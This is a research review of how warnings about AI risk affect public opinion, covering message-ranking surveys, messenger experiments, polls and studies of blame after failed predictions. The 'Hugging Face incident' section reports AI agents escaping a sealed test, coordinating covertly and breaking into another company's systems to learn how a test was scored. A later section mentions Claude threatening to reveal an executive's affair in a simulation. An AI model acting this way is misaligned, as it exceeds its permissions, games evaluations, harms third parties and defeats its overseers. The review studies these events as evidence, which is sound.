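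A frightening warning raises the most concern, but if the credibility result is right, readers trust it less from the start, and a critic may find it easier to discredit. Readers of the hope article have been told that precautions can work, so if no catastrophe follows, they can attribute that to precautions rather than to a false alarm. Nobody has tested either idea. The experiment also didn't test whether a warner who states a probability attracts less blame later.

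### How maximum difference scaling works

Campaigners often want to compare far more than three messages. Testing 18 messages and a control, with 300 people per group as in the Oxford experiment, would require 19 groups and 5,700 people. Maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff) needs fewer people because each person judges many messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) used it to compare 18 messages about AI in a survey of 1,063 Americans.

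Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each answer gives the order of five of the six possible pairs. If someone shown A, B, C and D picks A as the most compelling and D as the least, then A ranks above the other three, and B and C both rank above D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown.

Each respondent answered 15 of these questions and saw 60 messages in all, so each of the 18 messages came up about three times per person. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times.

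The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they chose it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. If a message about jobs appeared 3,500 times, and people chose it as most compelling 1,300 times and as least compelling 600 times, its score would be (1,300 − 600) ÷ 3,500 = 0.20. A message with the opposite results would score −0.20, and one that people chose equally often as most and least compelling would score zero.

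MaxDiff distinguishes between messages better than ratings do, because it forces people to choose, whereas many would rate everything 4 or 5 out of 5. But its scores are only relative. Every question produces exactly one "most" and one "least", so the average score across all messages is about zero, however good or bad they are.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages similar in length, ran the survey on 20 and 21 October 2025, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

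Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Those about children also scored very well, and more consistently than the messages on any other theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle and appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average of all. One unpopular line about AI as a therapist accounted for much of the mental health theme's poor result. The abstract calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

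Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their two co-authors work for the agency Blue State and a European think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They believe AI could cause human extinction, but they want campaigners to talk first about jobs, children and relationships. They think public anger about these issues could win safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that would also guard against a catastrophe. In the think tank's web summary, *From catastrophic to concrete*, they write that this strategy creates the conditions for successful regulation. They are more cautious in the full paper, where they acknowledge that such a campaign could stall after winning age limits for chatbots. They have no obvious motive to make extinction messages look bad, but the test supports a strategy they promote.

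The survey supports the strategy less firmly than the paper suggests. It was meant to find the messages most likely to get people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but respondents had no chance to do either. In the paper's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore be the most compelling of the 18 and still bring few people to a town hall meeting.

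### Why a low-ranked message can still raise concern

In the MaxDiff survey, people judged how compelling messages were, whereas the randomised experiments measured how reading a message changed people's concern. The MaxDiff result therefore need not contradict the experiments, in which extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe (Hoes and Gilardi) and a frightening article raised their sense of the risk (the Oxford student).

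Three hypothetical messages raise concern on a five-point scale by 0.45 points (jobs), 0.40 points (children) and 0.25 points (extinction). If people always prefer the message that affects them more, the extinction message ranks last every time and gets the lowest possible MaxDiff score, −1, even though it raises concern by 0.25 points. If all three effects were 0.30 points lower, the jobs message would raise concern by only 0.15 points and the extinction message would reduce it by 0.05, but the MaxDiff scores would be the same.

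People may not prefer the messages that affect them more. Someone who already worries about losing their job may choose a message about jobs because they agree with it, although it tells them nothing new. The same person may find an argument about extinction strange and unconvincing but still think the danger slightly more likely than before. In the AI Impacts poll, for example, respondents found the music argument compelling, but it barely changed their views.

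People can also be worried about harms that rank near the bottom of a list. Travis M.'s *Study Report* for the website Clearer Thinking describes an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans, who rated 16 possible harms from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation came first, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at everything and could reshape civilisation, came 13th, but its average rating was still above 2 (somewhat concerned). Only the suffering of AI systems themselves averaged below 2.

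Rankings also depend on how researchers word the items. In Seismic's earlier polling in five countries, slightly more people worried about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than on jobs (57%). In Travis M.'s list, jobs came fourth and relationships with AI companions 15th. The polls covered different people, but the items were also worded differently. People asked about damage to human relationships might think of a lonely child, while people asked about bonds with AI companions might think of a stranger in love with a chatbot.

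A MaxDiff survey can help choose which warnings to test for the cry-wolf question, but it can't measure how strongly people respond to a warning. If people who had read about a failed prediction ranked extinction messages lower than other people did, they might have become less responsive to extinction warnings, or the failed prediction might have made the messages about jobs look better by comparison.

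### Why some people reject the extinction statement

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many AI researchers and executives, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities polled Americans on the statement and found that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. To learn why people disagreed, it then asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans, recruited through Prolific, whether they agreed and why. Two researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and could assign an explanation to more than one theme.

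| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The percentages apply only to people who disagreed. The 23.4% who said AI would not cause extinction were about 80 people, or 7% of everyone surveyed. Others may also have doubted extinction but agreed with the statement anyway or gave a different reason for disagreeing.

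The most common objection was that AI is not as bad as pandemics or nuclear war, which is partly a reaction to the wording, since the statement names both. One person thought it unfair to put AI on the same scale, but added that AI "isn't inherently good". A person could reject the comparison and still want strict rules, so disagreement with the statement is a poor measure of indifference to AI risk. Rethink Priorities suggests that comparisons with other threats might provoke a backlash, but it did not show some people a version without the comparison to test this.

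Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43.3% compared with 27.8%), and many respondents mentioned climate change. The researchers found this difference while exploring several demographic comparisons, so they recommend confirming it in a larger sample.

None of the eight themes was that earlier warnings about AI had proved false, but one respondent gave that reason, recalling a research paper they wrote in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity and noting that 39 years had passed. This answer follows the cry-wolf chain, though the discredited warning was the respondent's own. It is only one of 342 answers, and it dates from 2023, when fewer people had encountered warnings about AI and critics had had less time to collect the ones that failed. The answers that AI is not a threat yet are also dated. One person felt safe because Siri could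 not reliably take down a text message, which is harder to argue now that AI agents have broken into a company's systems.

Rethink Priorities also acknowledges that self-reported reasons can be unreliable. Someone who had gradually lost trust after years of alarming headlines might well write that climate change was more urgent, so the low number of cry-wolf answers doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect.

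### Does the fear of death explain weak responses?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for the poor results of extinction messages. According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people protect themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and by avoiding or dismissing the reminder. A message that everyone will die would then fail because of its subject, however good the argument. The researchers concede that their use of the theory is "inferential", because they have no experiment showing that it applies to messages about AI.

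Reminders of death don't seem to be the main problem, because messages about other deadly subjects did comparatively well. In the paper's own test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality and mental health. In Travis M.'s survey, autonomous drones that kill without human oversight ranked sixth of 16, well above superintelligence and above AI-generated junk content, which isn't deadly. The stories that Trippenbach and colleagues credit with stirring the public are also about death. They show that Google searches about AI and suicide jumped after news reports that people had killed themselves following conversations with chatbots, and their focus groups kept returning to two teenagers who had died.

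A defender of the theory could answer that the theory is about a person's own death, and that parents who read about a dead teenager can act to protect their children. That may explain the suicide stories, but it doesn't explain the weapons, which could kill the reader as easily as a rogue AI.

The randomised experiments are also hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim. If people had defended themselves against the extinction messages, they should have kept their old opinions or held them more firmly, but on average participants became more concerned. The explanations that Rethink Priorities collected are weaker evidence against the claim, because people can't report defences they are unaware of. Many respondents dismissed the risk from AI by pointing to nuclear war and pandemics, which seems unlikely for someone trying not to think about death.

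The remoteness of the threat fits the evidence better. Most people have worried about work or know a child who spends too long online, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues also list remoteness among their explanations, along with people's difficulty imagining exponential growth. Their survey can't separate these causes, because the threat in an extinction message is deadlier, more distant and harder to believe than the threat in a message about jobs.

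An experiment could separate them by changing one thing at a time. Two groups could read warnings with the same source, timing and probability, but in one version humanity dies and in the other it survives under permanent AI control. If avoiding thoughts of death weakens the response, the first version should raise concern less than the second.

The theory may still be right about an earlier stage, when people choose whether to read a warning. Survey participants are paid to read what is in front of them, while anyone else can scroll past a headline about extinction. People who avoid thoughts of death might rarely read such warnings, even if the warnings work on those who do. Trippenbach and colleagues show that searches for "AI extinction" have stayed rare, but they also say that search data are volatile and a limited guide to what the public cares about. Showing people a page of headlines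 and recording which ones they open would be a better test.

### Length and humanlike wording

Travis M. tested whether longer, more vivid warnings frighten people more. The study randomly assigned 200 of its 403 respondents to read a one-sentence definition of each harm, and the other 203 to read the same sentence followed by a longer description with examples. The longer text on superintelligence described a scenario in which a billion AI systems, all smarter than any human, work together, and it closed with the possible end of all life on Earth. Average concern was 0.14 points higher on the 0-to-4 scale in the group that read the longer descriptions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

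The data don't quite support Travis M.'s conclusion that more detail doesn't meaningfully raise concern. Judging from the spread of people's average scores, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in concern runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.32, which includes an effect of 0.25 points like the one Hoes and Gilardi found on a scale of the same width. The experiment also had no group that read nothing about the harms, so it tested the extra detail and not the warnings themselves. The report suggests good reasons why the extra detail might add little, including that 74% of respondents said they already knew at least a moderate amount about AI.

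Messages can also differ in whether they use anthropomorphic language, which describes AI as if it were a person. Critics say this makes the public overestimate AI. In warnings about misalignment, saying that an AI "wants" or "schemes" also gives sceptics an easy target. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes readers' opinions. Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans with no background in computer science and randomly assigned them to read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in a humanlike or a plain version. For example, the humanlike version said that nobody understands how the models "think", while the plain one referred to the mechanisms behind them.

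The researchers had 815 respondents after excluding people who failed a reading test. They measured 13 outcomes, including opinions on who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it will replace human workers. They analysed the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. A Bayes factor of 4 in favour of no effect means that the data are four times as probable if the wording makes no difference as if it does. With both technologies combined, the Bayes factors favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other.

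These texts were neutral explanations of technology, so the result may not apply to warnings. If it does, someone describing a misalignment demonstration could avoid humanlike verbs with little loss of impact, and critics would have one less reason to dismiss the demonstration.

Another 97 people read texts about the dangers of AI, which Hou and colleagues called the "Doomsday" packet. It combined a paper on catastrophic risks, a news article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Anthropic's report on a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Afterwards these readers had a more negative view of AI's impact on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less faith in safety testing (a Bayes factor of 37). The Anthropic report was a misalignment demonstration, but the experiment can't show how much of the change that report caused.

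For these readers, the researchers compared answers before and after the reading, without using the neutral groups as a control. This works reasonably well for the question about society, which was the same both times. For safety testing and loss of control, they asked different questions the second time to avoid repetition. The later questions on loss of control included claims that were harder to accept, such as that people may become unable to turn advanced AI off, and agreement fell in every group. It fell by 0.14 points among people who had read about the dangers of AI, a change the researchers classed as inconclusive, and by 0.29 to 0.75 points in the four neutral groups. Judged against the neutral groups, the warnings seem to have increased concern, although the drop of 0.14 on its own suggests that they slightly reassured people.

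## Who gives the warning and what evidence backs it

A warning that AI could escape human control may sound like expert advice from a computer science professor and like a sales pitch from the head of an AI company. Warnings also rest on different kinds of evidence, from one person's forecast to a documented case of an AI system breaking its rules. Of the experiments that change only the messenger, the one with published results found little difference. The best-known comparison of evidence comes from focus groups, which can't show what caused participants' views to change.

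### Expertise, trustworthiness and motive

Source credibility has two parts. Expertise is how much the audience thinks the warner knows, and trustworthiness is how honestly the audience expects the warner to report it. An audience may rate an AI company executive high on expertise but low on trustworthiness, and a worried schoolteacher low on expertise but high on trustworthiness. Message credibility is separate from both, and is how true the content seems. The Oxford student who compared fear and hope measured how credible readers found each article, not what they thought of its writer.

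A listener could reason that an AI company would only call its own technology dangerous if it were true, since doing so invites regulation and may frighten off customers. Critics, however, dismiss such warnings as hype.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. She believes an executive would warn the public 60% of the time if the danger were serious and only 6% of the time if it were not, because the warning costs the firm money. After hearing it, she should raise her estimate to 0.10 × 0.60 ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.06), or about 53%. A second listener also starts at 10% but thinks the executive would warn 60% of the time in either case, because talk of danger helps the firm sell its product. He should stay at 10%. A third listener, who starts at 10% and puts the figures at 60% and 30%, should move to about 18%.

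Expertise matters in the same calculation. An honest executive who couldn't tell a serious danger from a slight one would be equally likely to warn in both cases, so the warning would carry no information.

How much a warner seems to give up also depends on what they ask for. A firm that wants every company to slow down would lose less than one that stops work alone, and might even gain if the rules held back its rivals, as David Sacks alleged of Anthropic. An individual's sacrifice can be clearer. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit in September 2026 over fears that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity. He had an insider's knowledge and had given up the job that might have made his motives suspect. An experiment could attribute the same warning to a current executive and to an employee who had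 resigned.

Trust in a company can also reassure people. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted AI companies were less supportive of restrictions on AI, while people who trusted the government were more supportive. These are correlations, but a plausible explanation is that someone who trusts a company may believe its warning and also assume that it will deal with the problem. Researchers who ask only "How much do you trust AI companies?" can't tell whether respondents are judging the companies' honesty or their ability to keep AI under control.

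### Experiments that change the messenger

Brodeur and colleagues' experiment on AI's environmental impact varied both the message and the source it cited. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to read one of four short texts. Two texts explained how AI could cut energy use in buildings, and two warned that AI's electricity consumption could rival that of whole countries. One version of each message cited a scientific source and the other a news article. Apart from the attribution and the link beneath it, the two versions had almost the same wording.

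Respondents then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive) and their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies on a similar scale. The table gives the effects compared with the control group.

| Message and messenger | Belief that AI helps the environment | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits, scientist | +20.4 | −2.5 |
| Benefits, news article | +20.7 | −6.0 |
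| Harms, scientist | −28.4 | +7.6 |
| Harms, news article | −30.4 | +3.3 |

The message changed beliefs about the environment a great deal, but who delivered it made little difference. For the warnings, the gap between the scientist and the news article was 2 points, and I estimate from the published standard errors that its 95% confidence interval is roughly −5 to 10.

 The largest difference in that range is about a third of the warning's effect.

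The results for regulation are less clear. The scientist's warning raised support by 7.6 points (p = 0.018) and the news version raised it by 3.3 (p = 0.32). This doesn't establish that only the scientist persuaded people, because the difference between the two warnings is 4.3 points, with an interval from about −2 to 11. The data are compatible with no messenger effect and also with one larger than the two warnings' pooled effect of 5.4 points. Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that the positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the 4.2-point drop was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.069).

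The messenger had a significant effect on only one outcome. People who read about AI's benefits from a scientist moved 9 points further towards an AI-enabled fridge than those who read the news version (p = 0.036). The 14 outcomes and two kinds of message gave 28 possible comparisons, so we would expect one or two to reach significance by chance.

The two versions of the messenger differed by only a few words. Neither version named a person, and the news articles reported scientists' findings, so readers could reasonably have given both the same weight. Neither messenger sold AI, so the experiment can't show whether people discount a warning from someone who stands to profit. Brodeur and colleagues cite a similar result by Hafner, Elmes and Read (2019), who compared four kinds of messenger in a study of home heating choices and found that the framing mattered but the messenger didn't.

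An experiment in China did include AI companies. Zhang (2026) published its raw data in June as *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults from an online panel each saw a mock post on the social media platform Weibo that described a risk from AI. The post came from an AI, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or "key opinion leaders" in science, who are popular online explainers of the subject. The risk was either "visible" or "invisible", presumably meaning whether people can observe it themselves. The survey software kept each of the 12 versions on screen for 40 seconds.

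Respondents rated their trust in AI and in science before and after the post. They also rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. No analysis of the results seems to have appeared by early October 2026, so the experiment doesn't yet show whether a company's warning is more persuasive than a scientist's.

The sample is also small for the question, with about 106 readers per source. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of about 1.3, a comparison of two sources has an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference but would often miss a smaller one. Testing whether the source matters more for invisible risks would be harder still, because each of the 12 versions had only about 53 readers. Since everyone saw a post about risk, the experiment can compare the sources' effects on fear but can't show how much any source raised it.

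### Whom people say they trust

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey that asked 2,000 American adults whom they trust for guidance on AI safety. The communications firm Bryson Gillette conducted it from 29 September to 5 October 2025. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the most trusted sources were university AI researchers, international bodies, AI researchers at non-profit organisations and independent technology journalists, while one in five respondents trusted no one.

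The answers varied with how much people knew about AI, which Bryson Gillette scored by whether they could identify what it can already do. The 15% with the lowest scores trusted AI company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university and non-profit researchers. Among the 24% with the highest scores, about a quarter trusted nobody. A company's warning might therefore persuade the least informed people most, though the survey didn't show anyone a warning.

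Stated trust is a poor guide to the messenger effect, which is the difference in response when randomly chosen people receive the same message from different sources. Bryson Gillette's survey did not measure this effect, because its respondents chose names from a list. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the control group rated its trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and in news media at 47, yet the scientist and the news article changed beliefs about the environment by almost the same amount. Perhaps people use trust to judge sources in the abstract but pay little attention to the source of a particular paragraph. Brodeur and colleagues planned to test whether the effects differed between people with high and low trust in scientists, which would have helped to explain this, but left the analysis for future work.

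People also don't necessarily hear from the sources they trust. Respondents to Bryson Gillette's survey got their information about AI mainly from social media, traditional news and science communicators. A university researcher might be the most persuasive source in an experiment but have little influence on public opinion, because few people hear from researchers.

People can worry about AI without trusting those who warn about it. Among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact, 30% trusted no one, compared with 20% of everyone surveyed. A year later, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Many people must therefore distrust these leaders while sharing a fear the leaders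 have voiced. They may have heard it from someone else, or their distrust may add to their fear, since a powerful technology looks more dangerous when people you don't trust control it.

### The Hugging Face incident

A warner who points to a real event relies less on the audience's trust. The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, became the most prominent example in 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. According to The Straits Times, neither company knew at first what was happening.

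METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* on 26 August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

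The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can leave a test environment, cooperate and break into another company's computers without anyone telling them to. The victim reported the break-in and outside investigators examined it, so listeners don't have to rely on an AI executive's word. OpenAI also admitted a failure of its own controls, which was more clearly against its interest than a forecast would be.

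The incident is weaker evidence that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Cheating on a test does not show that the agents seek power, and a critic can accept every fact in METR's investigation and still reject a prediction of human extinction.

### The dial tests

The messaging research firm Engagious used focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women to compare the two kinds of backing, executives' forecasts and the Hugging Face incident. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a script to record their reactions moment by moment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a first round on 28 and 29 July and a second on 13 and 20 August.

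In both rounds the script began with current problems, then covered catastrophic risks and ended with proposals for regulation. Engagious expected agreement about familiar harms to make listeners more willing to believe the unfamiliar ones. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

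In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says listeners no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

The finding makes sense, but it isn't a randomised result, and other changes to the script could have produced the difference. Engagious replaced the claim that AI is making people dumber, which had failed because users didn't think it applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. By Engagious' own theory, a better opening should make the later warning more believable. The August script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have disarmed sceptics before they could raise the objection. Participants responded by mentioning *Terminator*,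 *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

At least two weeks also passed between the rounds, so participants could have seen other news about AI, even if they hadn't heard about Hugging Face. The groups were also small. The summary doesn't include the number of participants or the dial scores, but if Engagious held one group of each kind per round, its conclusion about conservatives compares two groups in July with two in August. A couple of talkative sceptics in one group could have made the July results look worse.

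The comparison also changed the source and the evidence together, replacing executives' forecasts with an account of a past event that did not rely on the executives. Conservatives may have rejected the July warning because they distrusted the three men, forecasts, or authorities in general. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 29% of conservatives trusted no one on AI safety, which gives some support to the last explanation. The July test also cannot show whether all three names put conservatives off or only one of them.

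A randomised experiment could separate the effect of the source from that of the evidence by giving four groups the same script except for one paragraph. In that paragraph, either a company executive or a university researcher would present either a forecast or the incident. The hypothetical results below are increases in concern on a five-point scale, compared with people who read no warning.

| Evidence | Company executive | University researcher |
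|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Incident | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Here the researcher's advantage over the executive is 0.15 points when the evidence is a forecast and 0.05 when it is an incident, so the incident makes up for most of the executive's lack of credibility. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.1, a survey would need about 3,800 people per group, or some 15,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that 0.10-point reduction. That is about 24 times the size of Zhang's sample.

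Causes are similarly hard to separate in experiments that use misalignment demonstrations. To measure the effect of the Anthropic report in Hou and colleagues' "Doomsday" packet, for example, researchers would need to assign some readers to a version without the report.

Even a convincing incident may change beliefs more than policy views. In July, Engagious' participants supported six specific measures, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were more receptive to these measures than to "more regulation", and some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did. An account of the break-in doesn't address that fear, and might strengthen it for someone who concludes that AI agents make good weapons.

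### Opinion before and after July 2026

The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults on 22–28 June, just before the July break-in, and 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Anadolu's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026). That is up from 37% in 2021, so concern was rising well before any agent reached Hugging Face. If Pew repeats the question, its June figure could serve as a baseline for detecting any large effect the incident had on the public.

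Quinnipiac polled Americans before and after the incident. In September 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. This is evidence against a large general shift in opinion, but the question is a poor measure of fear about rogue agents, because a person can be alarmed by the break-in and still expect AI to help with their shopping.

In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of respondents who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. Both polls came after the incident. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about as large, the 95% confidence interval for the rise is about −1 to 7 percentage points, so the rise could easily be noise.

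The Anthropic resignation and the executives' calls for a slowdown also came in September, and 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed them. An increase between June and late September could therefore come from the incident, the warnings or the coverage of either. Polls conducted only in September can't show whether opinion changed. One example is the poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

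The longer trends resemble the political divide in Engagious' first round. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals coincided with three years of public warnings from AI executives. But the parties' leaders also took different positions on AI in those years, and people often follow their own side.

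The size of the partisan divide depends on the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A Politico poll from the same month, which the conservative outlet Blaze Media reported in *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), grouped people by their 2024 vote. In that poll, 72% on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17% on each side thought this almost certain. Many conservatives evidently take the danger seriously, so when a message fails with them, the cause may be the messenger or the evidence rather than the subject.

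## How people judge a warner when the predicted harm does not occur

The experiments on messengers measured how people respond to a warner before it is known whether the prediction will come true. People's opinion of the warner can change later, once the harm has had time to occur and hasn't. The most direct research on this is *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. As of May 2026, Caviola's list of publications showed no journal for the paper.

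Caviola and colleagues found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely disasters because they expect blame if nothing happens. In most of the studies, participants imagined giving a warning and said what they would do or how others would treat them. Those answers show what warners expect, which may differ from what would happen to them. Participants judged someone else's warning only in Studies 8 and 9.

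| Study | Participants' role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imagined giving a warning | Willingness to warn and fear of blame |
| 2a and 2b | Imagined giving a warning | Willingness to pay for anonymity |
| 3 | Imagined giving a warning | Preference for signing or staying anonymous |
| 4 | Imagined giving a warning | Worry about criticism |
| 5 | Imagined giving a warning | Willingness to warn after others had |
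| 6 | None (a simulation) | How warnings spread among experts |
| 7 | Imagined giving a warning | Willingness to warn with objective evidence |
| 8 | Judged a warning | How justifiable it was |
| 9 | Judged a warner | Trust and blame |

### Fear of blame

In Study 1, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risks who believed there was a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. Without a vaccine, the virus would kill millions of people. Participants could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm, but the money would be wasted if the virus never emerged. Half read that a warning would carry their name and half that it would be anonymous. Both groups read that decision-makers would take the warning seriously.

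Willingness to warn averaged 4.56 out of 7 among people who would have to warn publicly and 5.25 among those who could warn anonymously. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 in the public group and 2.90 in the anonymous group. Fear of blame therefore seems to make people less willing to warn, but it doesn't seem to stop most of them, since even the public group's average willingness was above the midpoint of the scale.

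The warning was well worth giving. If "millions" means at least two million deaths, a 5% chance of the virus means at least 100,000 expected deaths, and the vaccine would cost at most $100,000 for each expected life saved. But there is a 95% chance that the $10 billion spent on the vaccine would save no one. If the public judges experts by outcomes, it will blame most of those who recommend the vaccine, even though their advice is good.

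The 0.69-point gap in willingness could reflect more than fear of blame, because a public warner might also dread harassment or months of interviews. The promise that decision-makers would listen also made anonymity look better than it may be in practice, since an audience that can't see who is speaking has less reason to believe the warning. Caviola and colleagues recommend systems that let experts warn anonymously but publish their evidence and expertise, which would reduce this problem.

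### Unlikely risks and likely ones

If people fear blame for being wrong, they should fear it more when the harm probably won't happen. Study 2a tested this with 539 Americans who imagined warning about a storm that could strike within three months. For some, the storm had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and for others it had a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths was almost the same (1,000,000 and 990,000).

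Participants rated how willing they would be to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously, averaging 3.67 for the unlikely storm and 3.24 for the likely one. They also feared blame more when they warned about the unlikely storm (4.39 compared with 3.65). Nobody had to pay, so the ratings are better evidence that willingness differed between the two storms than of what people would spend.

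The experiment changed the disaster's size and probability together. A person who predicts 100 million deaths may expect to look hysterical whatever the odds, so the death toll could explain some of the difference. Adding a storm with a 1% chance of killing one million people, and another with a 99% chance of killing 100 million, would separate the effect of probability from that of the death toll. This matters for AI, where the least likely harms tend to be the largest.

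In Study 2b, 381 Chinese participants answered the same questions in Mandarin. They were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whether the storm was likely or unlikely, and they were particularly worried about blame. Caviola and colleagues suggest that China's more collectivist culture might make people care more about what others think. Fear of the authorities could also explain the difference. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for telling colleagues about a new virus.

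Elected officials showed the same pattern in Study 3, though more weakly. The 498 American local policymakers imagined warning residents in a newspaper article, either signed or anonymous, about a 1% chance of losing $100 million in revenue or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. On a five-point scale, where higher scores apparently meant a stronger preference for signing, the averages were 3.87 for the unlikely loss and 4.14 for the likely one. The difference may reflect a desire for credit as well as fear of blame, since politicians generally like publicity and a likely loss offers them credit for having spotted it.

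### What AI researchers expect

For Study 4, Caviola and colleagues recruited 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The researchers considered risks such as job losses, the suffering of AI systems and catastrophes, then imagined warning society and the government over the next five years about two kinds of risk. One was unlikely but severe, and the other was likely but moderately severe. The instructions treated both as equally important to prepare for. The researchers' worry about criticism averaged 3.56 for the unlikely risk and 2.96 for the likely one.

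This study is the closest to the debate about misalignment, and its scenario resembles the position of many researchers. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction or similar disempowerment, the same probability as for the virus in Study 1. Researchers who believe that estimate and say so in public should expect a 95% chance that the disaster will not happen.

Study 4 shows that researchers worry about criticism, but not how many have held back a warning. It also doesn't show that they were worried about what would happen after a failed prediction, because people can attack an AI warning on the day it appears, before anyone knows whether the prediction will come true. For example, Price (2023), the philosopher who objected to the talk of "fearmongering" in a *Nature* editorial, describes a *Washington Post* article published a week later. The article called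 existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who compared the claims to a religion.

This ridicule may have more to do with how strange a claim sounds than with how unlikely it is. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), Price's essay on lessons from cold fusion, describes "reputation traps", in which concern for reputation stops scientists from listening to unpopular views on high-stakes questions. Cold fusion is the claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature, and a physicist who takes it seriously risks ridicule. An AI researcher who worries about extinction may fear the same from colleagues. To test this, Study 4 would have needed a risk that is unlikely and severe but sounds ordinary, such as an AI error that crashes a national power grid.

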